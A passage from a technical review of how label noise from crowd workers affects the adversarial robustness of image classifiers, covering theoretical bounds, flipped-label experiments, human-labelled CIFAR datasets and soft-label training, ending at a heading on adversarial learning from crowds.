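The guarantee is stronger when measured against the true labels, where it limits adversarial risk to τ/(1 − 2η). Correct robust predictions disagree with the noisy labels at rate η, and a successful attack on an input raises the probability of disagreement there by at least 1 − 2η. For η = 0.3 and τ = 0.02, the adversarial risk is at most 5%, and more data can reduce it further. This does not contradict the 25% floor, because a halfspace in d dimensions cannot fit random errors once the number of items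 is much larger than d. The bound assumes that a robust halfspace exists, which is doubtful for raw pixels.

Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, drop the assumption about noise, so the labels may be wrong in any pattern. They assume instead that the inputs come from a family of well-behaved distributions that includes the standard Gaussian. Their algorithm fits a polynomial, limiting how often small random changes to an input alter the output, and then smooths the resulting classifier. The classifier's rate of disagreement with the labels is within O(τ) of the best halfspace's. The probability that an input lies within distance r of one that is classified differently is O(r + τ).

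The running time and the number of samples grow as d^Õ(1/τ²). For τ = 0.1, that is d^100, ignoring constants and logarithms, so the result shows what is possible in principle. The algorithm's error is also measured against that of the best halfspace for the labels as collected. If most workers mistake one kind of item for another, that halfspace may reproduce the mistake, and the algorithm would then learn to make it on perturbed inputs too.

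### What changes with workers of unequal skill

None of these theorems models each worker with a separate confusion matrix. Differences in skill alone would do little to limit where the theorems apply. If the buyer draws workers at random for every item, and each worker's error rate is the same for all items, the aggregated labels have uniform noise at the average rate. But errors usually depend on the item too, and the proof of Theorem 2 assumes that label corruption is independent of everything else.

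Part of the result still holds when noise is not uniform, because the proof requires only that each item have at least probability η of a wrong label, independently of the other items. Suppose aggregated labels are wrong on 5% of easy items and 40% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Uniform noise at the average rate of 22.5% would put the threshold for N = 100 at about 29,500 items. Using the minimum rate of 5% raises it to about 132,700. One can also apply the theorem to the hard items alone. If 50 balls cover them, about 15,200 items guarantee an adversarial risk of at least 1/8.

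The halfspace method suffers more because it needs one value of λ that matches the noise everywhere. With λ = 0.225, four wrong labels among ten hard items have a total weight of 3.1, against 1.35 for the six correct ones. On easy items the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones, so the two sides no longer cancel as the method requires.

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* explains that uniform noise preserves the expected ranking of classifiers. When workers' error rates vary across inputs, however, the worse of two classifiers can look better on the collected labels. Suppose one classifier is wrong on 10% of inputs, all of a kind that workers mislabel 45% of the time. Its mistakes add 0.1 × (1 − 2 × 0.45) = 0.01 to its expected rate of disagreement with the labels. Another is wrong on 5% of inputs, all of a kind that workers mislabel 10% of the time, so its mistakes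 add 0.05 × (1 − 2 × 0.1) = 0.04. The first classifier is therefore expected to disagree with the labels less often, although it makes twice as many errors.

The noise model closest to a real crowd is Massart noise, in which the error rate η(x) may vary with the input up to a ceiling η < 1/2. *Classification Under Misspecification* (2020) interprets it as a crowd in which biased workers receive a random share of the items and may choose harmful labels for them. Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin*, learn halfspaces under this noise with about 1/(τγ)² samples, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the best known efficient methods for uniform noise. They had to handle lower error rates on some items, which ought to help but break algorithms tuned to a constant rate. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart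 Noise* (2025) treats the same problem.

Their guarantee is an error of η + τ, where η is the ceiling on the label error rate. For the crowd with easy and hard items, this is 40% + τ, although the average label error rate is 22.5%. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite strong evidence that a broad class of polynomial-time algorithms cannot do better. The guarantee covers only unaltered inputs. A robust version would have to control the margin as well as the error, which Montasser and colleagues did for uniform noise.

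The effect of label noise also depends on whether errors are correlated. If the three workers with 30% error always make the same mistakes, majority voting leaves η at 0.3, and the threshold in the covering example stays at 22,100 items. If one careless worker labels a whole batch of similar items, the wrong labels are concentrated in a few balls, and other balls have none. The total number of wrong labels then overstates how much of the data they expose to attack.

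Finally, the joint methods train on soft labels, and it is less obvious what it means to fit those exactly. In the three-worker example, Dawid–Skene gives class B a probability of 0.8. A network that reproduced this distribution would answer B, and in the one case in five where the true class is A, the item would be an error point like any other. The relevant η is then the share of items on which q ranks a wrong class first. But none of the theorems covers a target that changes during training, as q does.

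## Experiments with artificially flipped labels

The theorems on adversarial risk require far more data than any image collection holds, so researchers need experiments to measure the effect of wrong labels in datasets of realistic size. They take a dataset whose labels are nearly all correct, replace a known share of the training labels with wrong ones, train a network, and attack it on correctly labeled test items.

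Researchers flip labels in several ways. A symmetric flip moves an item to any other class with equal probability. A pair flip always moves it to one particular neighbouring class, which imitates a common confusion. Some experimenters draw a new label at random from all the classes, including the right one. With ten classes, randomising 15% of the labels in this way makes only about 13.5% of all labels wrong.

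*Effective and Robust Adversarial Training against Data and Label Corruptions* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proposes ERAT, a method that also applies adversarial training to data with wrong labels. But ERAT deals with perturbations already in the training data and aims for accuracy on clean test inputs.

### Noise curves for ordinary training

Sanyal and colleagues built a simple test from two MNIST images, a 0 and a 1. They made 4,000 training items, each a copy of one of the images with Gaussian noise of variance σ² added to the pixels. They flipped a share η of the labels and trained a network with four fully connected layers, aiming for zero training error. They then attacked the network with 400 steps of PGD under an L∞ budget of 64/255, a quarter of the brightness range.

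When σ² was small, the copies of each digit were nearly identical, so the network could not separate a flipped 0 from a correct one. It did not fit the wrong labels, and both clean and adversarial error stayed low. When σ² was larger, the pixel noise made every item distinctive enough to memorise. Training error fell to zero, clean error rose, and adversarial error rose more. At σ² = 1, clean error stayed close to zero over a range of label noise rates while adversarial error jumped. Every run included flipped labels, so the comparison suggests that the harm comes from fitting them, as the theory predicts.

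Sanyal and colleagues also found that, in the network's last hidden layer, 0s that the attack had altered and the network classified as 1s lay close to the training 0s labelled 1. Stopping training early gave some protection. By iteration 20 the network had learned to separate the digits but had not yet fitted the flipped labels, and there were far fewer adversarial examples than at iteration 160, when it had fitted them all.

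On the full MNIST dataset, they trained a convolutional network for 60 epochs (passes through the data) with a share of the labels randomised, and attacked it with 20 PGD steps at several budgets. Adversarial error rose steeply with the noise rate, while clean error rose much more slowly. They published these results only as curves. The CIFAR-10 readings that Paleka and Sanyal used to estimate the data's effective dimension come from a later set of curves, for a DenseNet121 network. Even the larger of the two budgets, 0.004, is only about one of the 255 brightness steps.

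Label noise visibly affects the robustness of an ordinarily trained network only at such small budgets, because at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 the network misclassifies almost every adversarial input even when its training labels are correct. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) reprints scores of 94.64% clean accuracy and 0.15% robust accuracy for a network with an early, weak defence. At 8/255, label noise can visibly reduce robustness only in networks that have some to begin with, which in practice means adversarially trained ones.

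### Adversarial training fits fewer wrong labels

Sanyal and colleagues randomised 15% of the MNIST labels and compared ordinary with adversarial training. The ordinary network fitted every label. The adversarially trained network, with a budget of 0.3 and 30 attack steps, misclassified 997 training items, 994 of which had randomised labels. But about 8,100 of the 60,000 training images would have had a wrong label, so the network still fitted about 7,100 wrong labels, close to nine in ten.

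Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels*, followed the same effect through training. Their smallest example has 23 points in a square, two of them mislabelled. Ordinary training produces a small island of the wrong class around each mislabelled point. With adversarial training at a budget of 0.08, the islands shrink as the number of attack steps goes from one to four, and then disappear. Zhu and colleagues explain this by a kind of majority rule: correctly labelled points outnumber the mislabelled ones, and the classifier trains on each correctly labelled point together with attacked copies that spread over its neighbourhood. These copies cover the area where an island would otherwise form.

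Their main experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 10% to 40% of the labels flipped, using either symmetric or pair flips. On CIFAR-10 they trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs, with adversarial training using ten PGD steps and a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). Under ordinary training, accuracy on the mislabelled items, measured against their wrong labels, rose quickly after epoch 60 and matched accuracy on the correctly labelled ones by epoch 100. Under adversarial training, a large gap remained at epoch 100.

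Zhu and colleagues also sampled 100 random points within the perturbation budget around mislabelled items and measured the entropy of the network's predictions there, which shows how undecided it was. The entropy was always higher with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network had not firmly learned the wrong class in the region around these items, which is the region an attacker would use.

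With ordinary training, clean test accuracy also rose and then fell as the network memorised the flips, and it fell further at higher noise rates. Adversarial training largely removed the fall. On MNIST it brought accuracy close to that of training without noise, but on CIFAR-10 the wrong labels still reduced accuracy somewhat. The pattern held for a larger network. Adversarial training withstood pair flips better than symmetric ones, which is encouraging if real workers tend to confuse particular classes. Most of these comparisons measure clean accuracy, so they provide less evidence of how much wrong labels reduce robust accuracy.

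The two groups disagree on how strong the effect is. Zhu and colleagues found an even clearer gap on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, whereas the network of Sanyal and colleagues fitted most of the randomised MNIST labels. They used different networks and training settings, and the share of wrong labels that adversarial training does not fit probably depends on these choices.

Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on clean data. Sanyal and colleagues found that it fails to fit rare items, not just mislabelled ones, because an unusual dog among ordinary dogs resembles a labelling error. When they raised the L2 budget used in training a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 from 0 to 0.25 and then to 1.0, its clean training accuracy fell from 99.98% to 97.23% and 86.03%, and its clean test accuracy from 95.25% to 92.77% and 81.62%. They attribute part of the drop in test accuracy to rare items, because the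 test set contains similar ones. If workers err mostly on unusual items, adversarial training will discard some of their hardest correct labels along with their mistakes.

### Counting attack steps to find mislabelled items

Zhu and colleagues used the smoothing effect to detect wrong labels. For each training item, they defined κ as the number of PGD steps needed to make the network's prediction differ from the given label. If an image of a dog is labelled "cat" but the network already predicts "dog", κ is 0. If the network has learned "cat" only for that exact image, one or two steps are enough. A typical, correctly labelled item lies far from the class boundary, and its prediction may not change even after all ten steps.

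The usual way to find wrong labels is to look for a high loss, on the grounds that networks learn correct labels first. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, places this technique among the methods that select clean items for training. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric flips, many correctly and incorrectly labeled items had the same loss, so the result depended on a carefully chosen threshold. κ separated the two groups better. With 40% pair flips, the losses overlapped heavily, but κ still separated the groups. Zhu and colleagues show this in density plots but do not report how often either measure catches wrong labels, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

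Correctly labelled images can also have a low κ. Deer against confusing backgrounds had a κ of 2, and oddly shaped digits also scored low. The algorithm that Zhu and colleagues built on κ therefore changes a label only when κ is below one threshold and the loss is above another. It then replaces the label with the network's prediction and continues adversarial training.

One experiment used the corrected network to label CIFAR-10 images, some of which an attacker had altered with 20 PGD steps. When every image was attacked, the corrected network, trained on data with 20% symmetric label flips, labelled them better than a network given plain adversarial training on the same data. An ordinary network trained on clean labels did better on unaltered images, but its labels deteriorated sharply once more than about a fifth of the images were attacked, and were useless when all of them were.

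### Why robustness depends less on labels

Uesato and colleagues offer a reason why wrong labels might harm robustness less than expected. Let ℓ be 1 when two classes differ and 0 when they agree. The adversarial risk of a classifier f is at most

E[ℓ(f(x), t)] + E[max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x′), f(x))]

The classification term on the left is the ordinary error rate. The smoothness term on the right is the probability that an attacker can change the classifier's answer, and it does not depend on the labels. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network has 87% clean accuracy and 46% robust accuracy. Mistakes on clean inputs account for 13 points of its 54% adversarial error, and changed answers account for the other 41.

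Unlabelled images can help if most of the problem lies in the smoothness term. In one version of unsupervised adversarial training, an ordinary classifier trained on a small labelled set predicts labels for the remaining images, and adversarial training then uses all the images. Another version omits the predicted labels and penalises any difference between the network's output at x and at the attacked x′.

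To test how accurate guessed labels need to be, Uesato and colleagues took 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, kept the true labels of 4,000, and gave the other 16,000 labels with a controlled error rate. They measured robust accuracy against an attack of 20 small FGSM steps with a budget of 8/255. With random flips, robust accuracy hardly changed between 1% and 20% noise. When half of the 16,000 labels were wrong, it dropped by less than 10 percentage points and was still 8.0 points above the best method that did not use the additional images.

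Another experiment used errors that depend on the labeller. The labellers were base classifiers trained on between 500 and 20,000 other images, with error rates from 48% down to 7%, and each one's mistakes served as the label noise. Such a labeller fails on images that are hard for it and tends to fail in the same way on similar images, as an unskilled worker might. Robust accuracy was roughly level for labellers with error rates between 7% and 23%. With the 48% labeller, it was still 6.3 points higher than with the 4,000 true labels alone.

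Clean accuracy was much more sensitive. With ordinary training on these labellers' labels, each additional point of labeller error lowered clean accuracy by about 0.78 points, so going from the best labeller to the worst would lower it by about 32 points. Random flips did less harm because they average out over many similar images. With enough images, however, the network learns to copy its labeller's systematic mistakes, an effect that experiments with random flips alone would miss.

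These results are only partly reassuring. The 4,000 true labels were present in every condition, so at 50% noise only 40% of all labels were wrong. The attack was also weaker than another in the same paper, which reduced an adversarially trained network's robust accuracy from 52.93% to 47.10%. Each image had a label from only one simulated labeller, so the experiments did not test the effect of disagreement between labellers.

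With 4,000 labelled images alone, robust accuracy was 32.5%. Adding 32,000 unlabelled images raised it to 54.1%, compared with 55.5% when those images had their true labels. This hints that buyers of crowd labels may do better to pay for several labels on a small set of items and leave the rest unlabelled than to buy one doubtful label for each item. The unlabelled images have to resemble those in the task, though, since robust accuracy was 48.6% when they were collected from the web.

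### Label noise that adversarial training creates

Adversarial training may produce wrong labels even from a perfectly labelled dataset. It alters the input but keeps the label, and Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that the label may no longer fit. Suppose an attack makes a clear image of a cat ambiguous, so that the correct label distribution is now 90% cat and 10% other animals. Training still uses "cat" every time, so over many such images, about 10% of the labels differ from labels drawn from the correct distribution.

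Their theorem gives a lower bound on this noise. Let N again be the number of training items, and let Q be the average probability of the assigned label given the unaltered input, so that Q = 1 means no ambiguity at all. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of wrong labels in the attacked training set is at least

(ε/2)(1 − Q)(σₘ/L) − (ε²/4)σ_M − √(log(2/δ)/(2N))

Here L limits how steeply the true class probabilities change near an input, and σₘ and σ_M are the smallest and largest values of their curvature. The bound grows with the ambiguity 1 − Q and, for small budgets, with ε. It gives no guarantee for perfectly clear images. Dong and colleagues first prove the bound for an attacker who knows the true class probabilities, then add further error terms for attacks that come from a trained network.

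Rice and colleagues described robust overfitting in 2020. During adversarial training, robust error on test items first falls, then rises after a certain number of epochs even though the training loss keeps falling. Ordinary training on clean labels shows much less of this. According to Dong and colleagues, robust overfitting occurs because the network first learns what the attacked items have in common and later memorises labels that do not fit them, as ordinary networks do with flipped labels.

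Several experiments support the account. Dong and colleagues attacked each of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, then trained a network on this fixed set in the ordinary way. With an attack budget of 16/255, the network overfitted markedly. Neither the unaltered images nor images with random Gaussian noise caused this, even at a noise radius of 80/255, so large input changes alone are not enough. Robust overfitting also depended on the attack budget and on how clear the images were, as the bound suggests. When they trained a large network for more than 1,000 epochs, its robust error eventually fell a second time. Researchers had already seen this second fall in ordinary training, where it often required a good deal of label noise.

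The argument is weakest in its use of the word "true". A person shown a cat image attacked at 8/255 will usually still see a cat. If ten people would all still answer "cat", the inherited label is not wrong in the way a mistaken crowd label is. The experiments establish only that attacked inputs with inherited labels affect training as mislabelled items do. This still matters in practice because the effect would add to that of the workers' own errors.

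Dong and colleagues propose replacing the inherited label with a soft label, which mixes the original label with the rescaled class probabilities of an adversarially trained network. They report consistent improvements across models and datasets. *Soften to Defend* (2024) also connects robust overfitting with memorised noisy labels and refines the labels during training.

### Adding label noise on purpose

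Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) report in *NoiLIn* that adding wrong labels cures robust overfitting, which is odd if wrong labels also cause it. They started from CIFAR-10 with its labels intact and flipped some at random during training. Their preliminary experiments trained a ResNet-18 using ten PGD steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255, then tested it with AutoAttack, a strong standard attack, at the same budget.

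The effect of flipped labels depended on whether the attack step or the learning step used them. When only the attack used them, at rates from 5% to 50%, clean accuracy rose steadily and robust accuracy fell. Like the reversed FGSM step described earlier, the misdirected attacks produce training inputs that are hardly harder to classify than the originals. When only the learning step used flipped labels, robust overfitting weakened, and robust accuracy at the end of training improved as the noise rate went up to 30%. Using higher rates from the start of training could make it collapse. Flipping the labels for both steps had much the same effect as flipping them for learning alone.

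NoiLIn, a method derived from this, flips a share of the labels at the start of each epoch and raises the share whenever robust validation accuracy falls. It needs a lot of noise, often 40% or more. Added to one of the best training methods of the time, it improved clean accuracy by 2.2% and left robust accuracy unchanged.

Unlike the experiments in which flipped labels did harm, NoiLIn draws new flips in every epoch. With ten classes, 100 epochs and a constant noise rate of 40%, an item has its right label in about 60 epochs and each of the nine wrong labels in about four or five. No wrong label lasts long enough for the network to memorise it, and on average the network trains on a soft label that gives the right class 60% and each of the others 4.4%. In the experiments of Sanyal and colleagues, a flipped item keeps the same wrong label throughout training, and the network eventually fits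 it. Redrawn noise thus keeps the network from becoming too sure of any label, including the inherited labels that Dong and colleagues regard as doubtful.

The benefit is also limited, appearing mostly at the end of training, where the comparison is with a network that has already overfitted. At the best epoch, the gain in robust accuracy was slight. Some apparent gains were not real, since pair flips in the learning step sharply raised measured robustness against the CW attack by making the attack's gradients uninformative. Wrong labels that are fixed in the dataset still do harm. *Nrat* (2024), which proposes a method for training sets with mislabelled items, reports that adversarial training typically performs worse as the noise rate rises.

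A learner could imitate redrawn noise on a crowd-labelled dataset by using the label of one randomly chosen worker for each item in each epoch. An item with two votes for A and one for B would then count as A in two thirds of the epochs, which on average is the same as training on the vote shares. But redrawing only varies the labels of items on which workers disagree. If all three workers make the same mistake, the item has the same wrong label in every epoch.

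### What flipped labels isolate and what they leave out

Flipping labels artificially lets the experimenter know which labels are wrong, change the noise rate while keeping everything else the same, and check whether the network has fitted a particular error. Real workers usually make more errors on harder items, which makes it difficult to separate the effects of label noise and item difficulty.

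Even after aggregation, a crowd-labelled dataset differs from one with artificially flipped labels, because having several labels per item reveals where errors are likely. Looking up the damage for the three-worker crowd of the earlier example on the 20% noise curve after majority voting, or on the 10% curve after the weighted rule, ignores this information. Suppose three workers, each right 80% of the time, label items from two classes and err independently. They agree on 52% of the items, and their shared answer is wrong on only 1.5% of these. On the other 48% the vote is split, and the majority is wrong on 20%. More than nine in ten of the errors left after majority voting are therefore among the items on which the workers disagreed. A dataset with uniform flips has no such disagreements, so the learner has to find the errors through the loss, κ or some other property of the network.

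Artificially flipped labels also aren't tied to individual workers. If a worker who is right 60% of the time and another who is right 90% of the time each label half of the items, 25% of the labels are wrong on average. An experiment with 25% uniform flips matches that average but leaves out the difference in reliability between the two halves. The base classifiers of Uesato and colleagues did differ in skill, but each experimental run used only one of them. A method that estimates workers' skill needs labels from workers it can tell apart, so these curves cannot show how much robustness it would recover.

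## Studies with real human labels

Real workers find some images harder than others, and they confuse some classes far more than others. Comparing their errors with random flips requires a dataset with both human and trusted labels. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) introduces two such datasets, with human labels collected on Mechanical Turk for the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

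### Human labels for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Each CIFAR-10 image shows one of six kinds of animal or four kinds of vehicle. Three workers labelled each of the 50,000 training images, for $0.03 per page of ten images plus a bonus for those who completed more pages than average. Wei and colleagues never used the official labels to reject an answer, and they blocked only workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern. They published the labels as CIFAR-10N, in several versions:

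| Version | Label given to each image | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random 1, 2 and 3 | The first, second or third label submitted | 17.23%, 18.12%, 17.64% |
| Aggregate | Majority vote, or a random pick if all three labels differ | 9.03% |
| Worst | A wrong label if any worker gave one | 40.21% |

At least one of the three labels is wrong on 40.21% of the images, so all three are right on 59.79%. The three workers agreed on 60.27%, so they all gave the same wrong label on 0.48%, or about 240 images. If they had erred independently and spread their errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, there would be about three such images, and majority voting would have left about 6% of labels wrong instead of 9%.

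Confusions that workers shared account for much of this. Workers often mistook trucks and automobiles for each other, and did the same with similar animals. Their errors also depended on the individual image as well as its class, so a confusion matrix describes these workers' errors only approximately.

CIFAR-100N, the second dataset, has one worker's label per image, and 40.20% of the labels are wrong. The workers first chose one of 20 groups of related classes and then a class within that group, and 25.60% of the labels are in the wrong group. Some CIFAR-100 images have more than one correct label, so some of the labels counted as wrong are correct.

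### Human errors compared with uniform noise

Paleka and Sanyal used both datasets to test whether human errors harm robustness as much as random flips do. For each dataset, they trained ResNet34 networks separately on the original labels, the human labels, and the original labels with uniform flips at the human error rate. That rate was about 9% for CIFAR-10, where they used the majority vote, and about 40% for CIFAR-100. (They describe the CIFAR-100 labels as majority votes too, although each comes from a single worker.) They trained every network until it fitted all its labels, including the wrong ones, and then attacked it with PGD under various L∞ budgets.

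On both datasets, uniform flips led to higher adversarial error than human errors did. On CIFAR-10, the network that had fitted the human labels was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels. The results are available only as curves, so the gap is hard to quantify.

Paleka and Sanyal attribute the difference to where the human errors fall, since wrong labels confined to rare items can be nearly harmless. To check whether people err on unusual images, they used a memorisation score, which measures how much the loss on an image rises when the image is left out of training. A high score suggests that few other training images resemble that image. The CIFAR-10 images workers had mislabelled scored higher on average than the rest of the dataset. This supports the explanation only if the scores were computed with the correct labels. A network trained without a mislabelled image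 is unlikely to predict its wrong label, so the image would score high on that label however ordinary it looked.

Another possible explanation is that people tend to confuse neighbouring classes. In CIFAR-100N, 36% of the wrong labels are at least in the right group, compared with about 4% for uniform flips. A truck that someone labels "automobile" probably lies near the boundary between the two classes, where an attacker can already change the network's answer, so fitting the error exposes few additional images. Fitting a truck labelled "frog" can create a region of error among images that were previously safe. Flipping labels between the classes people confuse, but on randomly chosen images, could separate the two explanations. Paleka and Sanyal's three sets of labels do not include this case.

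Human labelling errors seem to harm clean accuracy more than synthetic ones do. Wei and colleagues tested existing methods for noisy labels on both human and synthetic noise, found consistent gaps in performance, and concluded that human noise poses additional challenges. This fits earlier results from Uesato and colleagues, who found that systematic mistakes by simulated labellers hurt clean accuracy much more than robust accuracy.

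Paleka and Sanyal's result concerns networks with ordinary training. Adversarially trained networks fit fewer wrong labels, so the extra harm that random flips do compared with human errors may be smaller for them.

### Mistakes and ambiguous images

So far, every label that departs from the official one has counted as an error. Often it is one, as when a hurried worker clicks "cat" for a plain photograph of a dog. But if the photograph is so blurred that the animal could be either, two careful workers may give different labels without either making a mistake. The votes can look the same in both cases:

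| Photograph | Votes for "cat" | Votes for "dog" | Workers who chose "cat" | Suitable training target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear picture of a dog | 3 | 7 | Often wrong on other images too | Dog 100% |
| Blurred animal | 3 | 7 | As reliable as the other seven | Cat 30%, dog 70% |

For the clear picture, aggregating the labels into one removes the three mistakes. A soft label of 70% would instead train the network to be less certain about an obvious dog. A network that matched this target would have log-odds of only 0.85 in favour of "dog", compared with 4.6 for a network that is 99% sure. If both networks' scores change equally fast around the image, an attacker can flip the less certain network's answer with a much smaller change to the image.

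A single label for the blurred picture discards information. Adversarial training on the label "dog" would push the network to predict "dog" confidently throughout the region around the picture, including at points where most people might see a cat. The soft label lets the network split its probability between the two classes.

Dawid–Skene cannot make this distinction, because it assumes that every item has one true label and treats all disagreement as error. Suppose that "cat" and "dog" are equally common, that reliable workers are right 90% of the time, and that careless ones are right 60% of the time. For the clear picture, the odds of "cat" against "dog" are (1/9)⁷ × (0.6/0.4)³, or less than one in a million. For the blurred picture, they are (1/9)⁷ × 9³, or 1 in 6,561. Dawid–Skene therefore infers a label distribution that is more than 99.9% "dog" in both cases.

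The q of the joint methods has the form of a soft label, but it expresses doubt about which answer is true. With enough votes this doubt disappears, even if people remain divided. For the blurred picture, more votes would make q even more certain, while the vote shares would settle near 30% and 70%.

The shares are also unreliable when there are only a few votes. If 70% of careful workers would call the blurred animal a dog, a group of three will all say "dog" 34% of the time, and the majority will say "cat" 22% of the time. A buyer with two or three labels per item cannot tell much about how ambiguous an item is from its votes alone.

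### Training on the shares of human votes

CIFAR-10H has enough votes to estimate these shares well. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected the votes on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 for *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They recruited 2,571 people on Mechanical Turk and asked each to classify 200 images, 20 from each class. After every 20 images they added an obvious one as an attention check, and they removed the 14 people who scored below 75% on these checks. The others gave 511,400 labels, about 51 per image. The images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so people disagree more often than they would on sharper photographs, but most of the disagreement is still concentrated in about 30% of the images.

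Let v(k) be the share of people who chose class k for an image. Training uses the soft-label loss of the joint methods, with v in place of q, and keeps v fixed.

Peterson and colleagues first tested the effect on unaltered images. They trained eight network architectures from scratch on 9,000 of the images at a time, using either the vote shares or the standard labels. On the 50,000 images of the usual training set, average accuracy was 84.5% with vote shares and 83.5% with standard labels. The advantage grew to two points (51.4% against 49.4%) on images less like the training data, such as zebras that the network should classify as horses.

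Peterson and colleagues first trained a second set of networks on the 50,000 images with standard labels, then fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10H images, again with one or the other kind of label. They also tested whether any soft label would suffice by giving every image in a class that class's average vote shares, so that all cat images had the same target. Networks trained on these averages predicted human votes on held-out images less well than networks trained on each image's own vote shares, so the information about individual images matters.

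They also tried training with one label per image, drawn again from that image's votes in every epoch, much like picking one worker's label at random. This worked about as well as the soft labels, and for some architectures it gave a lower loss on new images. They report these comparisons only for unaltered images.

### Attacks on networks trained with vote shares

Peterson and colleagues compared the two kinds of fine-tuned network under FGSM and PGD attacks. The networks had seen the same images and differed only in the labels used in the last stage of training. The attacks used L∞ budgets from 4 to 8 brightness steps out of 255. The paper reports the results for 4, having found no significant differences between budgets.

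Under FGSM attack, training on vote shares raised accuracy for five of the eight architectures, left it unchanged for one, and lowered it by one and three points for the other two. The largest gain was from 17% to 29%. Averaged over the eight, accuracy rose from 20.8% to 24.5%, and the loss on attacked images fell by half, from 5.65 to 2.83.

With enough steps, PGD removed nearly all of the gain in accuracy, leaving 0% for the networks trained on standard labels and 1% for those trained on vote shares. An accuracy of 1% is not useful robustness, especially since 4/255 is only half the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The FGSM gains therefore mainly show that a single-step attack is too weak a test.

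Peterson and colleagues conclude that networks trained on vote shares take much more effort to attack, because their loss rose more slowly during PGD and levelled off sooner. But a lower loss can also mean that a network gives its wrong answers with less confidence, and training on vote shares teaches networks to be less confident. Under FGSM, six of the eight networks trained on vote shares had a loss above ln 10 (about 2.30), which is the loss of a network that gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10%. Lower confidence is still useful to someone who relies on the network's stated probabilities, but it doesn't hinder an attacker who only needs a wrong answer.

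Peterson and colleagues cite distillation, in which a network trains on another network's soft outputs, as a sign that soft labels can support robustness. But Carlini and Wagner had already broken a defence based on distillation with the CW attack in 2016, which is another reason for caution.

None of these networks were adversarially trained. Testing whether human soft labels improve an effective defence would require using them as targets in adversarial training, then evaluating the networks against strong attacks such as AutoAttack. There is some reason to expect a benefit on ambiguous images, where training on a single label encourages too much confidence, but the experiments of Peterson and colleagues do not test this.

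### Where robust classifiers make their errors

The votes in CIFAR-10H can also show which images are hard for networks that do have adversarial training. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, define the label uncertainty of an image with official label c as

u = 1 − v(c) + max over k ≠ c of v(k)

If everyone gives the official label, u is 0. If another class has as many votes as the official one, u is 1 and the image is ambiguous. If everyone chooses the same other class, u is 2 and the official label is almost certainly wrong. If the voters were careful, u can therefore distinguish an ambiguous image from a wrong official label, but it cannot distinguish ambiguity from careless voting. For example, both photographs in the dog-and-cat table have u = 1 − 0.7 + 0.3 = 0.6 if the official label is "dog".

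More than 80% of the CIFAR-10 test images have a label uncertainty u below 0.1, and about 2% exceed 0.7. The average is also below 0.1. Since u is never smaller than 1 − v(c), the share of people who contradicted the official label, people in CIFAR-10H must have contradicted it less than 10% of the time on average. CIFAR-10N's workers did so about 17.7% of the time on images from the same collection, so more than two fifths of their wrong labels probably come from hurried work or the way the task was presented rather than from ambiguous images.

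Zhang and Evans trained networks of several sizes, with and without adversarial training, and checked them at intervals during training. As a network became more accurate, the average uncertainty of the images it still misclassified increased. The same was true of the leading models on RobustBench, a public ranking of adversarially trained networks. The unattacked images that these models misclassified had an average uncertainty between 0.17 and 0.23, at least about twice the overall average.

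To explain this, Zhang and Evans consider two classes whose points form overlapping clouds. A learner puts its boundary between the clouds, so its errors cluster near that boundary, where inputs could pass for either class. People are likely to disagree about these inputs, and an attacker can move one across the boundary with only a small change.

The same argument affects estimates of how robust any classifier could be. Earlier researchers assumed only that a classifier makes some minimum share of errors, then looked for the place where those errors would expose the fewest other inputs to attack. In the two-cloud example, this place is the far end of one cloud, where no sensible learner would make errors. Zhang and Evans instead require the misclassified images to have an average uncertainty of at least 0.17.

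For classifiers with a clean error of at least 8%, this lowers the estimated maximum robust accuracy at 8/255 from about 90% to about 82%. The best model at the time reached 66%. The 82% estimate comes from a greedy search that may overlook a less exposed set of errors, so the true maximum could be higher.

However, disagreement accounts for only a small part of the errors. If the average uncertainty of a model's misclassified images is 0.23, at most 23% of them can have an uncertainty of 1 or more. On most of the images these models get wrong, the official label was still the most common human answer.

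### Abstaining on uncertain images

A classifier could abstain when people would disagree about the input's label. Zhang and Evans tried this on one adversarially trained network with a perturbation budget of 8/255. When the network abstained on the 2% of test images with label uncertainty above 0.7, its clean accuracy rose from 89.7% to 90.3% and its robust accuracy, measured with AutoAttack, rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. The best possible choice of 2% of the images would have raised robust accuracy to 60.7%.

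These figures imply that the network had correctly classified roughly 60% of the removed images without an attack, but only about 15% under attack. Because there were few of these images, they contributed only about 1.7 points to the adversarial error of 40.5%. The other 39 points came from images on which people mostly agreed.

Abstaining in this way also requires about 50 human votes on each new input, which would make the classifier largely unnecessary. Zhang and Evans tried to replace these votes with confident learning, which uses a network's own predicted probabilities to find likely label errors. The images it flagged corresponded only weakly to those with high human uncertainty. A buyer of crowd labels therefore has human votes for the training items, where they can influence what the network learns, but not for the inputs an attacker will later alter.

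## Two methods for adversarial training on crowd labels

Two published methods attack the training inputs while estimating the true labels and the workers' skill. A-LFC ("adversarial learning from crowds") appeared in 2022. MALC, from 2026, adds a rule for items the network misclassifies. The papers share three authors.

### The A-LFC objective

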